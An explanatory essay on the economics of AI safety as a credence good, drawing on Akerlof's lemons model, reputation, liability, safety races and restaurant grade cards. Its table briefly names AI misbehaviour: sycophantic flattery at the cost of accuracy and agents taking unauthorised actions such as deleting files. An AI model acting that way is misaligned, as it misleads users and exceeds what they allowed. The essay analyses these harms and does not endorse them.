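# Does consumer choice reward safer AI products when users cannot observe safety?

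## What kind of good is AI safety, and what can a user see of it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer for their users. Several companies offer them, and a user who dislikes one can open another in the same browser. In most markets, the ability to switch pushes sellers to improve, because a café with bad coffee loses customers to the café next door. Whether it also pushes AI developers to make safer products, meaning ones that avoid doing harm, depends first on whether users can tell which products are safer.

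### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify the qualities of goods by whether and when a buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. A buyer can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before paying, but can judge an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after purchase. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the organ is diseased. The patient cannot find that out without further, costly information.

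These labels fit individual qualities better than whole products. A car's colour is a search quality, its comfort on a long drive is an experience quality, and its crash protection is a credence quality, since most owners never learn how well it would protect them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces two uses of the word "credence" to Darby and Karni. In the first, the buyer does not know what she needs and relies on the seller's diagnosis, as with a car mechanic. In the second, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. AI safety is mostly a problem of the second kind, since most people know without expert advice that they would prefer a harmless assistant.

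Nelson was mainly interested in how much power buyers have with each kind of quality. A shopper can see before paying whether a dress matches its advertisement, so a lie gains the seller little. With tuna, the buyer's power lies in not buying the brand again. Even that power does not deter every false claim. Nelson's example is Pepto-Bismol, a stomach remedy whose makers have an incentive to call it the most soothing even if it is the least soothing one on sale. The threat of not coming back is also weaker for a credence quality, because customers who got the bad version return as readily as those who got the good one. A developer that advertises the safest assistant on the market is in much the same position as the maker of the stomach remedy, except that trying the product does even less to expose a false claim.

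### Safe for whom?

"Safe" covers at least three different things here, and what a user can see of each differs. Two of them are user safety and third-party safety. User safety is how far a product avoids harming its own user, for instance with wrong medical advice. Third-party safety is how far it avoids harming people who neither bought nor used it, such as the target of a fraud written with its help. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares these two kinds of harm to those at stake in a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured the people in the car, and also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the choice of car.

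Developer conduct, meaning what a company does with its models and whom it sells them to, is a separate matter. A company could give the public a well-behaved assistant while licensing the same technology for surveillance.

A user learns something about user safety from daily use, though less than she may think. She learns almost nothing about third-party safety that way, because the harm happens to other people. She can't see a company's conduct in the chat window either, but it may still be the easiest of the three to learn about, because contracts and lawsuits are public events that journalists can report, unlike error rates.

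The table breaks this down for seven properties people have in mind when they call an assistant safe or unsafe. The entries are based on reasoning about how an ordinary user encounters each property, not on measurement, and some could be one level higher or lower.

| Property | Who suffers the harm | When an ordinary user can notice | Can anyone trace the harm to one product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (the model declines a request) | The user, if it declines harmless requests; third parties, if it declines too few dangerous ones | After use, and at once, for needless refusals; hardly ever for missing ones | Yes for needless refusals |
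| False answers | The user, and anyone who relies on the user's work | After use if events test the answer; otherwise never | Often, if the user kept the answer and used one assistant |
| Sycophancy (the model agrees and flatters at the cost of accuracy) | The user; sometimes family or colleagues | After use, with difficulty, since a flattering answer feels like a good one | Seldom: a bad decision has many causes |
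| Handling of private data | The user, and people the user writes about | Before use, only the written policy; the practice itself only if a leak becomes public | Seldom: many companies hold the same data |
| Resistance to misuse | Third parties, such as victims of fraud or hacking | Never from one's own use | Sometimes, if investigators obtain the offender's records |
| Unauthorised actions by agents (assistants that act on a computer by themselves) | The user and third parties | After use, if the action leaves a visible mark such as a deleted file; otherwise never | Usually, where activity logs exist |
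| Contribution to a catastrophe | Everyone, users or not | Never in time to affect the choice | Doubtful: several models and many people may have played a part |

Needless refusal is the only row with an entry that nearly every user will notice. So in the most visible safety property, users see the drawback of caution but not the times the same rule stopped someone else from doing damage.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a theoretical preprint that has not gone through peer review, put a similar imbalance into a formula. They suppose that a more reliable model gives each user a benefit *v* and costs each user some delay or inconvenience *ℓ*. Everybody feels the delay. Only a share *λ* of users can understand evidence of reliability, such as an audit report, and take the benefit into account when choosing. On average, then, the market sees the better model's advantage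 as

*λv − ℓ*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is worth 10, the delay reduces the model's value by 3, and one user in five can read the evidence. The more reliable model is better by 7, but its perceived advantage is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so buyers as a group would rate it slightly worse than the unreliable one. Zhang and colleagues built the formula for error rates, but it would also fit any kind of safety that slows a product down or makes it decline more requests.

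### Why a false answer can be either kind of good

Users complain more easily about false answers than about any other safety failure, and accuracy is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. If an assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, the visitor finds a locked door. If it writes a program that does not run, the programmer knows within seconds. In both cases the user discovers the error quickly and with little effort, and can tell which answer was wrong.

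If any of those conditions is missing, the answer becomes a credence good. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only in unusual cases. It runs and the programmer is satisfied, but the input that exposes the fault may not arrive for a year. Legal or medical advice can persuade a layperson and still be wrong, and the person may never find out, or may find out only after signing the contract or skipping the treatment. Whether a user can spot an error depends as much on what the user knows as on the question. A tax adviser would notice a wrong answer about deductions when she read it, while her client would file the return without noticing.

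Invented references fall between experience and credence qualities. Anyone can check in a minute whether a cited article exists, but many people will not, so a quality they could in principle experience works in practice like one they take on trust. Darby and Karni's definition already allows for this, since it distinguishes credence qualities by the effort or expense of getting the extra information.

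Even a user who catches an assistant's mistakes needs to know whether a rival would have made fewer before she can choose between them. Zhang and colleagues note that she may be unsure whether a substantially better answer was feasible at all. Counting errors is a slow way to compare assistants. Suppose one gets 2% of answers wrong and another 4%, and a very diligent user checks fifty answers from each. By elementary probability, the worse assistant has about a 61% chance of showing more errors. In the remaining 39% of cases, the two tie or the worse one looks better. So even when one assistant's error rate is double the other's, which is a large difference in quality, checking a hundred answers leaves her not far from guessing.

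### Does repeated use teach people to judge?

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested this directly with a deliberately faulty algorithm. In December 2021 they recruited 1,263 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each of sixteen rounds, participants had sixty seconds to estimate the number of dots in an image, too little time to count the 942 to 3,084 dots it contained. They then saw the same image again with the algorithm's estimate and entered a revised guess. Each guess earned 15 cents, minus 0.02 cents for every dot of error.

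The algorithm counted the dots in three patches at the edge of the image and scaled the average up to the whole. The researchers had made the dots denser in the centre, so its estimate was always too low. They randomly assigned people to four groups, all of which received the estimate. One group received nothing else, one also received an explanation with the sampled patches marked on the image, one learned the true number after each round, and one received both the explanation and the true number. The table gives the average distance of the revised guesses from the algorithm's estimate and from the truth, in natural logarithms, where 0.69 means being off by a factor of two.

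| What participants received | Participants | Distance from the algorithm | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 324 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Estimate and explanation | 314 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Estimate and true number | 312 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| All of these | 313 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

People who received only the estimate moved towards it in all sixteen rounds, and the shift was statistically significant in all but one. They did not drift away from it over time. Even people whose first guess lay between the algorithm's figure and the truth moved towards the estimate, though they would have earned more by ignoring it. Some participants noticed the problem and wrote afterwards that the numbers seemed too low, but another thought the algorithm was overestimating.

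The explanation made people trust the algorithm less and guess worse. People can notice that advice is biased without knowing what to use instead. Showing them the true number cut the error by nearly half, though Biermann and colleagues doubt that this came from a better understanding of the algorithm. Last round's true number is a good starting point for the next guess.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. The algorithm was inaccurate, but most people were even less accurate without it. In the first round the true number was about 1,600 dots, the algorithm's estimate was about 600 and the typical unaided guess was about 400, so relying on the estimate was sensible for many participants and does not prove that they could not judge it. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revision of the same study, still reports that most people without aids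 could not assess the algorithm, but it puts little weight on the credence-good reading because such results depend heavily on the task and setting. The explanation also did less harm once the researchers excluded implausibly low guesses.

The revision adds a group of 302 people who received both aids and saw images on which the algorithm was alternately accurate and inaccurate. They followed it more closely when it was accurate. People can evidently learn when to rely on a machine if somebody explains it and always tells them the right answer. Chatbot users seldom get that help, but an estimation game of about fourteen minutes may well understate how much a person learns in a year of use on familiar subjects. For unfamiliar subjects, where people arguably need the assistant most, the group that got no feedback seems the closer comparison.

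Two newer papers suggest that people make systematic errors in judging advisers. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants forecasts of stock prices. Participants offered the most for forecasts from an algorithm, although these were no better than forecasts from experts or other participants. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a preprint with 1,351 participants across five studies, experienced participants favoured the adviser that was better most of the time, even when its occasional failures made it worse on average. This matters for safety because an unsafe assistant may give slightly better answers on most days and disastrous ones on a few.

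### What a user does see

According to Zhang and colleagues, a user choosing an assistant can see its subscription price, rough speed, interface design, fit with other software, and perhaps a few headline results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Price is a search quality, and a user can judge speed within minutes of a free trial. Users can read benchmark scores before purchase, but for most people the scores are closer to Nelson's stomach remedy, since they can't repeat the tests or easily tell what a few points' difference means for their own questions. A high score in mathematics or programming also doesn't show how a model handles a request from a fraudster.

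Users would not learn much more about an AI product's safety by inspecting it more closely. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate directly. They add that even specialists find it notoriously hard to explain the decisions of neural networks, the kind of program these assistants are built on.

The news is the remaining way a user could learn about the rows of the table marked "never", but its coverage is uneven. Reporters hear about the failures that somebody discovers and discloses, so a company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results can seem more dangerous than a competitor that does not look for failures.

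### What choice would need in order to reward safety

Askell and colleagues set out the standard argument from the economics of product safety. If consumers have accurate information about how safe a product is, prefer safer products and act on that preference, they will refuse the unsafe product or pay less for it, and the company will lose reputation as well as sales. For AI assistants this comes down to four conditions on the user's side:

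1. Users notice a difference in safety, either first-hand or through a source that they trust, such as a newspaper or an auditor.
2. They care about the difference enough to give up something else that they like, such as speed or a lower price. For user safety, self-interest is enough. For third-party safety and developer conduct it takes some concern for strangers.
3. A safer alternative exists that does the job, and they can identify it.
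4. They move, by switching to that alternative or by shifting part of their use to it, if they already multi-home (use two or more assistants side by side).

Only users who meet all four conditions put pressure on a developer, and their number cannot exceed the number who meet the hardest one. That pressure can also work against safety. Users who notice needless refusals and slow answers, care about them, find a less cautious rival and switch to it meet all four conditions, but they reward less caution. Askell and colleagues add that the company must also know how safe its product is, because a developer that misjudges its own risks will not provide the level of safety customers want, even if they are well informed and willing to pay for it.

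## If buyers cannot see safety, does competition still supply it?

Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In their models, competition can still supply quality that buyers cannot see if something other than buyers' own judgement penalizes sellers for lowering it. It is an open question what would do this for AI safety.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

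*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) offers an explanation for why a nearly new car sells for so much less than one still in the showroom. After driving a car for some months, an owner knows whether it is good or a lemon, meaning a defective car. Buyers don't know, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars sold are lemons.

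In the lemons problem, buyers who cannot tell good products from bad pay only an average price, and good products that cost more to supply leave the market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, has a version with only two qualities, restated here for an imaginary market in AI assistants. Suppose that people would pay $20 a month for a careful assistant and $10 for a careless one if they could tell them apart. Serving a subscriber costs a careful developer $16 a month and a careless one $6. Half of the assistants on sale are careful. Buyers know this proportion but not which assistants are careful, so a sensible buyer will pay at most the average, $15. At that price a careful developer loses $1 a month on every subscriber and withdraws. Buyers realise that only careless assistants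 remain and now pay no more than $10. The market loses every careful subscription, though each would have been worth $4 a month more to the buyer than it cost to supply.

Whether careful assistants stay on sale depends on their share of the market. If 80% of assistants were careful, the average value would be $18 and both kinds would stay on sale. Below 60%, the average would not cover the careful developers' costs. Even at 80%, a careful developer could earn at most $2 a month per subscriber while a careless one could earn $12, so each careful developer would be tempted to turn careless. Improving wouldn't let a developer charge more than its competitors, either. In a market of ten equal developers, one that turned careful would spend $10 more per subscriber and raise the average value by only $1, and the other nine would benefit as much as it did. As Akerlof notes on his first page, when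 buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the sellers as a group.

With many grades of quality the result can be worse. Akerlof supposes that cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and that a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners whose cars are worth more than that withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

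### What carries over to AI assistants

The market for AI assistants has plainly not collapsed, so some of Akerlof's assumptions must fit it badly.

He assumes that the seller knows the quality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. But the developer of an unsafe model may not know how unsafe it is. The same survey describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a developer that relied on the benchmarks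 would have missed the problem.

In Akerlof's analysis, if buyers and sellers are equally ignorant of quality, trade goes on normally at a price that reflects the expected quality, because sellers don't know which items are good and so have no reason to withdraw them. This may partly explain why AI assistants sell so well despite their hidden faults. But it doesn't help safety, because a company can't earn more by selling a safer assistant if nobody knows which assistant is safer.

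The lemons model also works through price, and many people use AI assistants for free. A buyer who suspects that a $10,000 car is a lemon walks away, but someone with doubts about a free chatbot can try it without risking any money, so those doubts do not make the market collapse. However, when both assistants are free, developers cannot charge more for quality, so the careful developer has higher costs and no extra revenue per user to cover them.

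AI developers differ from used-car sellers in two more ways. The owner of a used car is usually a stranger who sells once, while a developer has a brand and wants the same customers next month, so it has a reputation to protect. A car is also good or bad before its owner decides to sell, while a developer chooses how much to spend on safety and can change that with each new version. So the more useful question about AI is whether building the safer product is profitable for the developer.

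### When only some users can read the evidence

Zhang and colleagues study this question with two competing firms. Their comparison, λv − ℓ, multiplies the share of users who understand the evidence (λ) by the benefit of a more reliable model (v), then subtracts the model's inconvenience (ℓ). This leaves out the cost of supplying the model. In their full analysis, the more reliable model costs *c* more for each user served, and the firm that builds it pays a fixed development cost, *F*.

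Users are spread evenly along a line with one firm at each end. A user's position represents everything besides quality that ties her to one firm, such as habit, a familiar interface or links to other software, and *t* measures how strong these ties are. Each firm chooses a low- or high-quality model, the better firm may pay for certification that raises λ, and then both set prices. All the information is truthful, and the only obstacle is that some users can't use it.

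If both firms stay with low quality, each earns *t*/2. If one firm upgrades and buys no certification, its profit before the fixed cost is

(3*t* + λ*v* − ℓ − *c*)² / 18*t*.

When λ*v* equals *c* + ℓ, the last three terms cancel and the expression is *t*/2, as before. So the safer firm gains only if λ*v*, the part of the benefit that buyers recognise, exceeds *c* + ℓ, the extra cost plus the inconvenience.

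This example again uses invented numbers, with *t* = 10, *v* = 10, ℓ = 1 and *c* = 2. If both firms are low-quality, each earns 5.00. The table shows what happens when one of them upgrades, before it pays the fixed cost.

| Share of users who can act on the evidence (λ) | Safer firm's price | Rival's price | Safer firm's market share | Safer firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
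| 0.2 | 11.67 | 10.33 | 48% | 4.67 | 5.34 |
| 0.3 | 12.00 | 10.00 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 13.00 | 9.00 | 55% | 6.05 | 4.05 |
| 1.0 | 14.33 | 7.67 | 62% | 7.61 | 2.94 |

In every row, the better model is worth 7 more per user than it costs, counting the inconvenience, and only the share of users who can read the safety evidence changes. When one user in five can read it, the firm that upgrades loses money, and the rival that did nothing earns more than before. When everybody can read it, the profit of a rival that doesn't upgrade falls to 2.94. If the rival upgraded too, each firm would earn 5.00 minus its fixed cost, so both firms upgrade if the fixed cost is below about 2.06, and neither makes extra money from it. Competition works the same way in the café example, and it depends on customers being informed.

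A fixed cost widens the gap between what is profitable and what is useful. At λ = 0.6, upgrading adds 1.05 to a firm's profit, so a firm facing a fixed cost of 2 would not build the better model. Users and firms together would gain about 3.8 from having one such model on the market, according to Zhang and colleagues' welfare formula. They call this a quality trap, in which everyone stays with low quality although the better technology exists and is worth its price.

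In the model, making it easier to switch does little to make safety profitable if users can't see it. With *g* = λ*v* − ℓ − *c*, upgrading changes the firm's profit by *g*/3 + *g*²/(18*t*), so the break-even point does not depend on *t*. If switching became twice as easy, with *t* falling from 10 to 5, the gain at λ = 0.6 would rise from 1.05 to 1.10, and the loss at λ = 0.2 would shrink from 0.33 to 0.32. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that firms compete on what buyers notice, so more competition can lead them to compete harder on speed, convenience and price but not on reliability.

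The algebra is a textbook model of competition, but nobody has measured λ, *v* or *c* for real assistants, and the preprint gives no estimates. The assumptions are also fairly strong. Users who cannot read the evidence give the better assistant no credit, while real users might guess from a company's name. The game is played once, so users cannot learn and firms cannot build trust. Each firm sells the same product to everyone, although a developer could offer a more expensive, more reliable version to hospitals and banks, where the share of informed buyers is presumably higher.

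### Reputation as a substitute for inspection

The oldest reply to the lemons problem is that sellers want to be trusted. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) uses this idea to explain why firms keep promises that no court enforces. A trusted seller can charge more than its costs, and the extra is called a reputation premium. If the seller secretly cuts quality, it saves money at first, but buyers find out, tell each other and stop paying the premium. The seller therefore keeps quality up as long as the future profit from being trusted is worth more than the saving. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains why rivals don't compete the premium away. A newcomer has no reputation, so at first it has to sell good products at the price of poor ones, and the premium it earns later only repays that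 early loss.

For AI safety the argument comes down to one comparison. Suppose a safeguard costs *s*, the chance that the public discovers its absence is *d*, and the company would then lose future profit of *R*. Skipping the safeguard does not pay if

*s* < *d* × *R*.

Suppose the safeguard costs $20 million a year and a scandal would cost the company $200 million. Skipping the safeguard saves money on average if the yearly chance of discovery is below 10%. At 25%, the expected loss is $50 million, so the company keeps the safeguard. At 5%, the expected loss is $10 million, and a company that cared only about profit would drop it.

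Late discovery has a similar effect. If the truth could come out only after five years, the company would save $100 million by then, and it would stay honest only if the chance of discovery were at least 50%. With interest at 10% a year, the required chance rises to about 67%, because the savings come before the loss. Many safety failures are both rare and slow to surface. For example, a safeguard that stops an AI from helping someone build a biological weapon might make no visible difference for decades.

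Unlike inspection, reputation doesn't require every user to notice a problem. One journalist, researcher or former employee can discover it, and everybody else only has to hear about it and believe it. This makes reputation more promising for AI than the first row of the table above suggests. Zhang and colleagues are still doubtful, because users who don't know whether they were served well give each other little useful feedback, and a reputation built on that feedback is slow and unreliable. Askell and colleagues add that waiting for failures exposes customers and the public to them, which is a serious drawback if some failures are irreversible.

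For reputation to reward safety, the public must also blame the right company. If people reacted to a scandal by trusting all AI assistants a little less, ten equal developers would share the $200 million loss. The one at fault would lose $20 million, the same as the cost of one year's safeguard, and its expected loss would be lower still if discovery were uncertain. Reputation would then work like Akerlof's average, with the whole group bearing the loss from one member's carelessness.

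Finally, the developer must have profits to lose. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a price war that pushes prices down to cost removes the reason to behave well. A developer that gives its assistant away may still have a lot to lose in subscriptions, business contracts or the future profits its investors expect, but one that expects to run out of money next year does not.

### Harm to people who are not customers

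The discussion so far has assumed that an unsafe product harms its buyer. When it harms someone else, companies have much less incentive to make it safe, and giving buyers better information does little to change that.

In the two-firm example, suppose the benefit of 10 is split into 1 for the user and 9 for strangers, such as people whom the better model protects from fraud. Suppose also that all users can read the evidence, so that λ is 1. A user who thinks only of herself sees a benefit of 1, which does not cover an inconvenience of 1 and an extra cost of 2. The firm that upgrades earns 4.36 instead of 5.00, less than it earned when one user in five understood a benefit that was entirely her own. Sympathy would make the upgrade profitable if users gave a stranger's loss a bit more than 22% of the weight of their own, since 1 + 0.22 × 9 is about 3. The outcome here depends on how much people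 are willing to give up for strangers, and an audit cannot supply that willingness.

A shared risk, such as an AI-assisted epidemic, creates a further problem even for people who would be among the victims. Suppose 100 million users would each pay $5 a month to be rid of the risk, and they could remove it by all moving to a safer assistant, at a cost to each of $2 a month in money and inconvenience. If everyone moved, each would be $3 a month better off. But if each move removes one hundred-millionth of the risk, a user who moves alone pays $2 and gets a fraction of a cent in benefit. Each does better by leaving the move to others, so nobody moves. Economists call this free-riding. Each move is worth $5 a month in total across all 100 million people, so someone who cared about the others as much as herself would move.

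In cases of misuse, the customers who cause the harm also choose their assistant, and a fraudster looks for the one that refuses least. If 95% of ordinary users moved to a careful developer, the one remaining lenient developer would lose most of its income, but it could still serve the fraudsters as long as it stayed in business.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these problems under market failures. It says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. In its example, a system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, and the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. It also says that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have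 voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet about how well these work over the long term.

Askell and colleagues explain how competition can push companies to spend less on safety. Suppose coming first is worth more than coming second, because the leader gains customers who find it hard to leave and gets first claim on scarce staff, data and computer chips. One company then cuts its safety spending to move faster. Its rivals become less likely to come first, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies may end up in much the same order as before, but all their products are riskier.

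A small example with invented payoffs shows why good intentions may not stop this. Two developers each decide whether to spend three more months on testing. If both test, each earns 6. If both skip it, each earns 4. If only one skips it, that one earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each developer earns more by skipping, whether the other tests (8 instead of 6) or skips (4 instead of 1). So both skip, and each earns 4 instead of the 6 they would have earned by both testing. Economists call this a collective action problem. Some of these problems benefit the public, such as price wars, which lower prices for customers. But a safety race also harms people outside the industry.

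Askell and colleagues present this as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. Being first is not always an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes, and some research finds that they often do better. Staff and investors also care about more than profit. Pharmaceutical companies gain a lot from being early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and buyers together have made safety failures expensive in established industries. Their paper dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, but its point about missing incentives applies wherever regulators, courts and buyers do not yet do this.

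### Companies that build on someone else's model

AI developers sell to people who use chatbots, but also to many companies that use a model inside their own products. These companies may be harder to mislead about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain and reaches a more hopeful result.

In Tsoy's game, one developer, the provider, supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot might give a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would then face a damaged reputation or a fine. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee and decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the firms compete for customers. More safety work always reduces accidents, but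 with diminishing returns.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more trips and take business from the others. The agency gains from the business it takes, but the industry as a whole does not.

In a numerical example using Tsoy's formulas, competition raises safety above the level that would maximise the firms' joint profit, but going from two firms to five lowers it. The example assumes that the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), that doubling the safety work halves the cost of accidents, and that the firms' own spending, not the provider's, sets the final level of safety. With two firms, safety is about 29% above the level that would maximise joint profit. With five, it is about 91% above the corresponding level for five firms. But safety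 is about 20% lower with five firms than with two, because competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, and therefore the value of avoiding accidents.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its safety work helps every firm that uses the model, but it earns only the share of that benefit it can win in bargaining over fees. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as its customers and charges a flat subscription, and that its safety work carries over to their tasks with strongly diminishing returns (an exponent of one half). It then does a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. The firms make up for the shortfall, each paying separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

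This result depends on accidents costing the firms something. Tsoy assumes they do, but a firm is fined or loses reputation only if somebody notices the accident and connects it to the firm. In the same example, safety would fall by half if firms bore only a quarter of the accident costs. Business customers probably notice more than individuals, since they handle thousands of conversations and receive the complaints. But they have less reason to notice or care when the harm falls on somebody who never contacts them.

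Tsoy acknowledges other limits. The model covers frequent, lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risk, which small repeated losses and gradual learning from accidents don't seem to describe well. In the model's basic form, the provider suffers no reputational loss or liability when something goes wrong, so it can't show whether a scandal would push the developer itself to be safer. It also assumes that additional safety work never makes an AI model less useful, which removes the inconvenience that causes much of the harm in Zhang and colleagues' model. That assumption is reasonable for an agency that wants its chatbot to stop inventing refund rules, but less so for safeguards that make an AI model refuse some of its customers' requests.

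### Liability without informed buyers

A liability rule makes a company pay for harm that its product causes, which gives the company a reason to prevent the harm even if none of its customers know the risk exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) combines Akerlof's problem with harm to outsiders, such as people whom an AI system profiles wrongly and who never learn why. It argues that when the harm is large and well hidden, disclosure alone will not restore the incentive to prevent it, and liability rules must do so.

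In Zhang and colleagues' model, liability reduces the extra cost of a safer product by the payments the developer expects to avoid. If upgrading prevents harm of *h* per user and courts make the developer pay a share *m* of such harm, the extra cost falls from *c* to *c* − *mh*. Suppose that no user can read the evidence and that the better model prevents a harm of 9 per user to third parties. Without liability, a firm earns 4.05 if it upgrades and 5.00 if it does not. If courts charge developers for 40% of the harm, the upgrade saves 3.6 per user in payments, which is more than its extra cost, and the firm that upgrades earns 5.20.

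Who should be liable is a harder question. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who relies on an AI system that sometimes makes things up. The expert can put effort into checking its output, and the developer can invest in accuracy, but nobody outside the company sees how much it invests. If the expert is liable, she has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert may check less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable is better only when her checking is essential, and that the case for making the developer liable grows as the technology becomes more accurate. Their model probably understates how much developers would invest without liability, because it leaves out their concern for reputation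 and makes liability their only reason to invest.

Companies can also accept liability voluntarily, as Akerlof's theory predicts, since a guarantee on a used car protects the buyer against a lemon. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software produced, which De Chiara and colleagues see as a way for the company to commit itself to avoiding infringement. Customers do not have to inspect the software if its maker has promised to pay for its mistakes. Such a promise reassures the customers who sign the contract, but anyone else who is harmed would still have to go to court.

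Courts have difficulty with AI, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. It also notes that model developers, application builders, deploying businesses and users share responsibility. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes neither safety spending nor profits, since the provider charges higher fees. Adding new liability increases the reward for safety but reduces the profits that pay for it. Zhang and colleagues warn that very heavy liability could keep useful products off the market or make models refuse too much.

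Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it has. Askell and colleagues mention this in a footnote and add that the loss could also be too large for an insurer to cover. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and removes a one in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard prevents an expected $100 million of damage a year, so it is well worth buying. But a company worth $100 billion would go bankrupt in the disaster, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, half the cost of the safeguard. The company's worth also limits what it can lose from a damaged reputation.

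## Have buyers rewarded safety in other markets where it was hard to see?

The reputation argument assumes that customers leave a seller once they learn its product is unsafe. With restaurants, airlines, carmakers and companies that hold personal data, customers' responses depended on whether they could see the harm, could trace it to one seller, suffered it themselves, and had a comparable alternative.

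### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Diners can't see the kitchen, and people who fall ill a day or two after a meal can seldom be sure which meal caused it. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to post its health inspection results in restaurant windows. From 16 January 1998 inspectors issued a card after each visit, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s and the numerical score for anything lower. The county had inspected restaurants for many years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

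Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched the inspection scores of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 with their quarterly revenue from sales-tax records. Inspectors visited at random times, so for part of 1998 some restaurants had hygiene grade cards and similar ones did not, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score rose or fell. Once a restaurant had to display its card, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, a B raised it by 0.7%, and a C lowered it by 1%. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

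In cities in the county that were slower to adopt the rule, restaurant owners could choose whether to show the card. An A raised revenue there by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or a C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet, which let restaurants with poor grades hide them.

Restaurants also responded. Compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Some of that rise probably came from inspectors' leniency, because an unnatural number of restaurants now scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. But points lost for building faults, such as bad ventilation, fell by about as much as if a fifth of those faults had disappeared. An inspector can't easily overlook a fault that the next inspector will find, so at least some of the improvement was real. A revenue shift of a few per cent was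 apparently enough to produce it.

The revenue data stop at the end of 1998, so they can't show whether customers kept paying attention. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, 58% of restaurants had an A at the start and 83% had one by 2003. Customers could then learn less from an A than before, whether kitchens had become cleaner or inspectors more lenient. Leniency is a concern because Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scores for similar kitchens in New York.

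*Digitizing Disclosure* describes a later experiment, run with the city of San Francisco and the restaurant review website Yelp, which shows that presentation matters even when the information is already public. When Yelp began to post hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to receive a second.

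### Did the grade cards make diners healthier?

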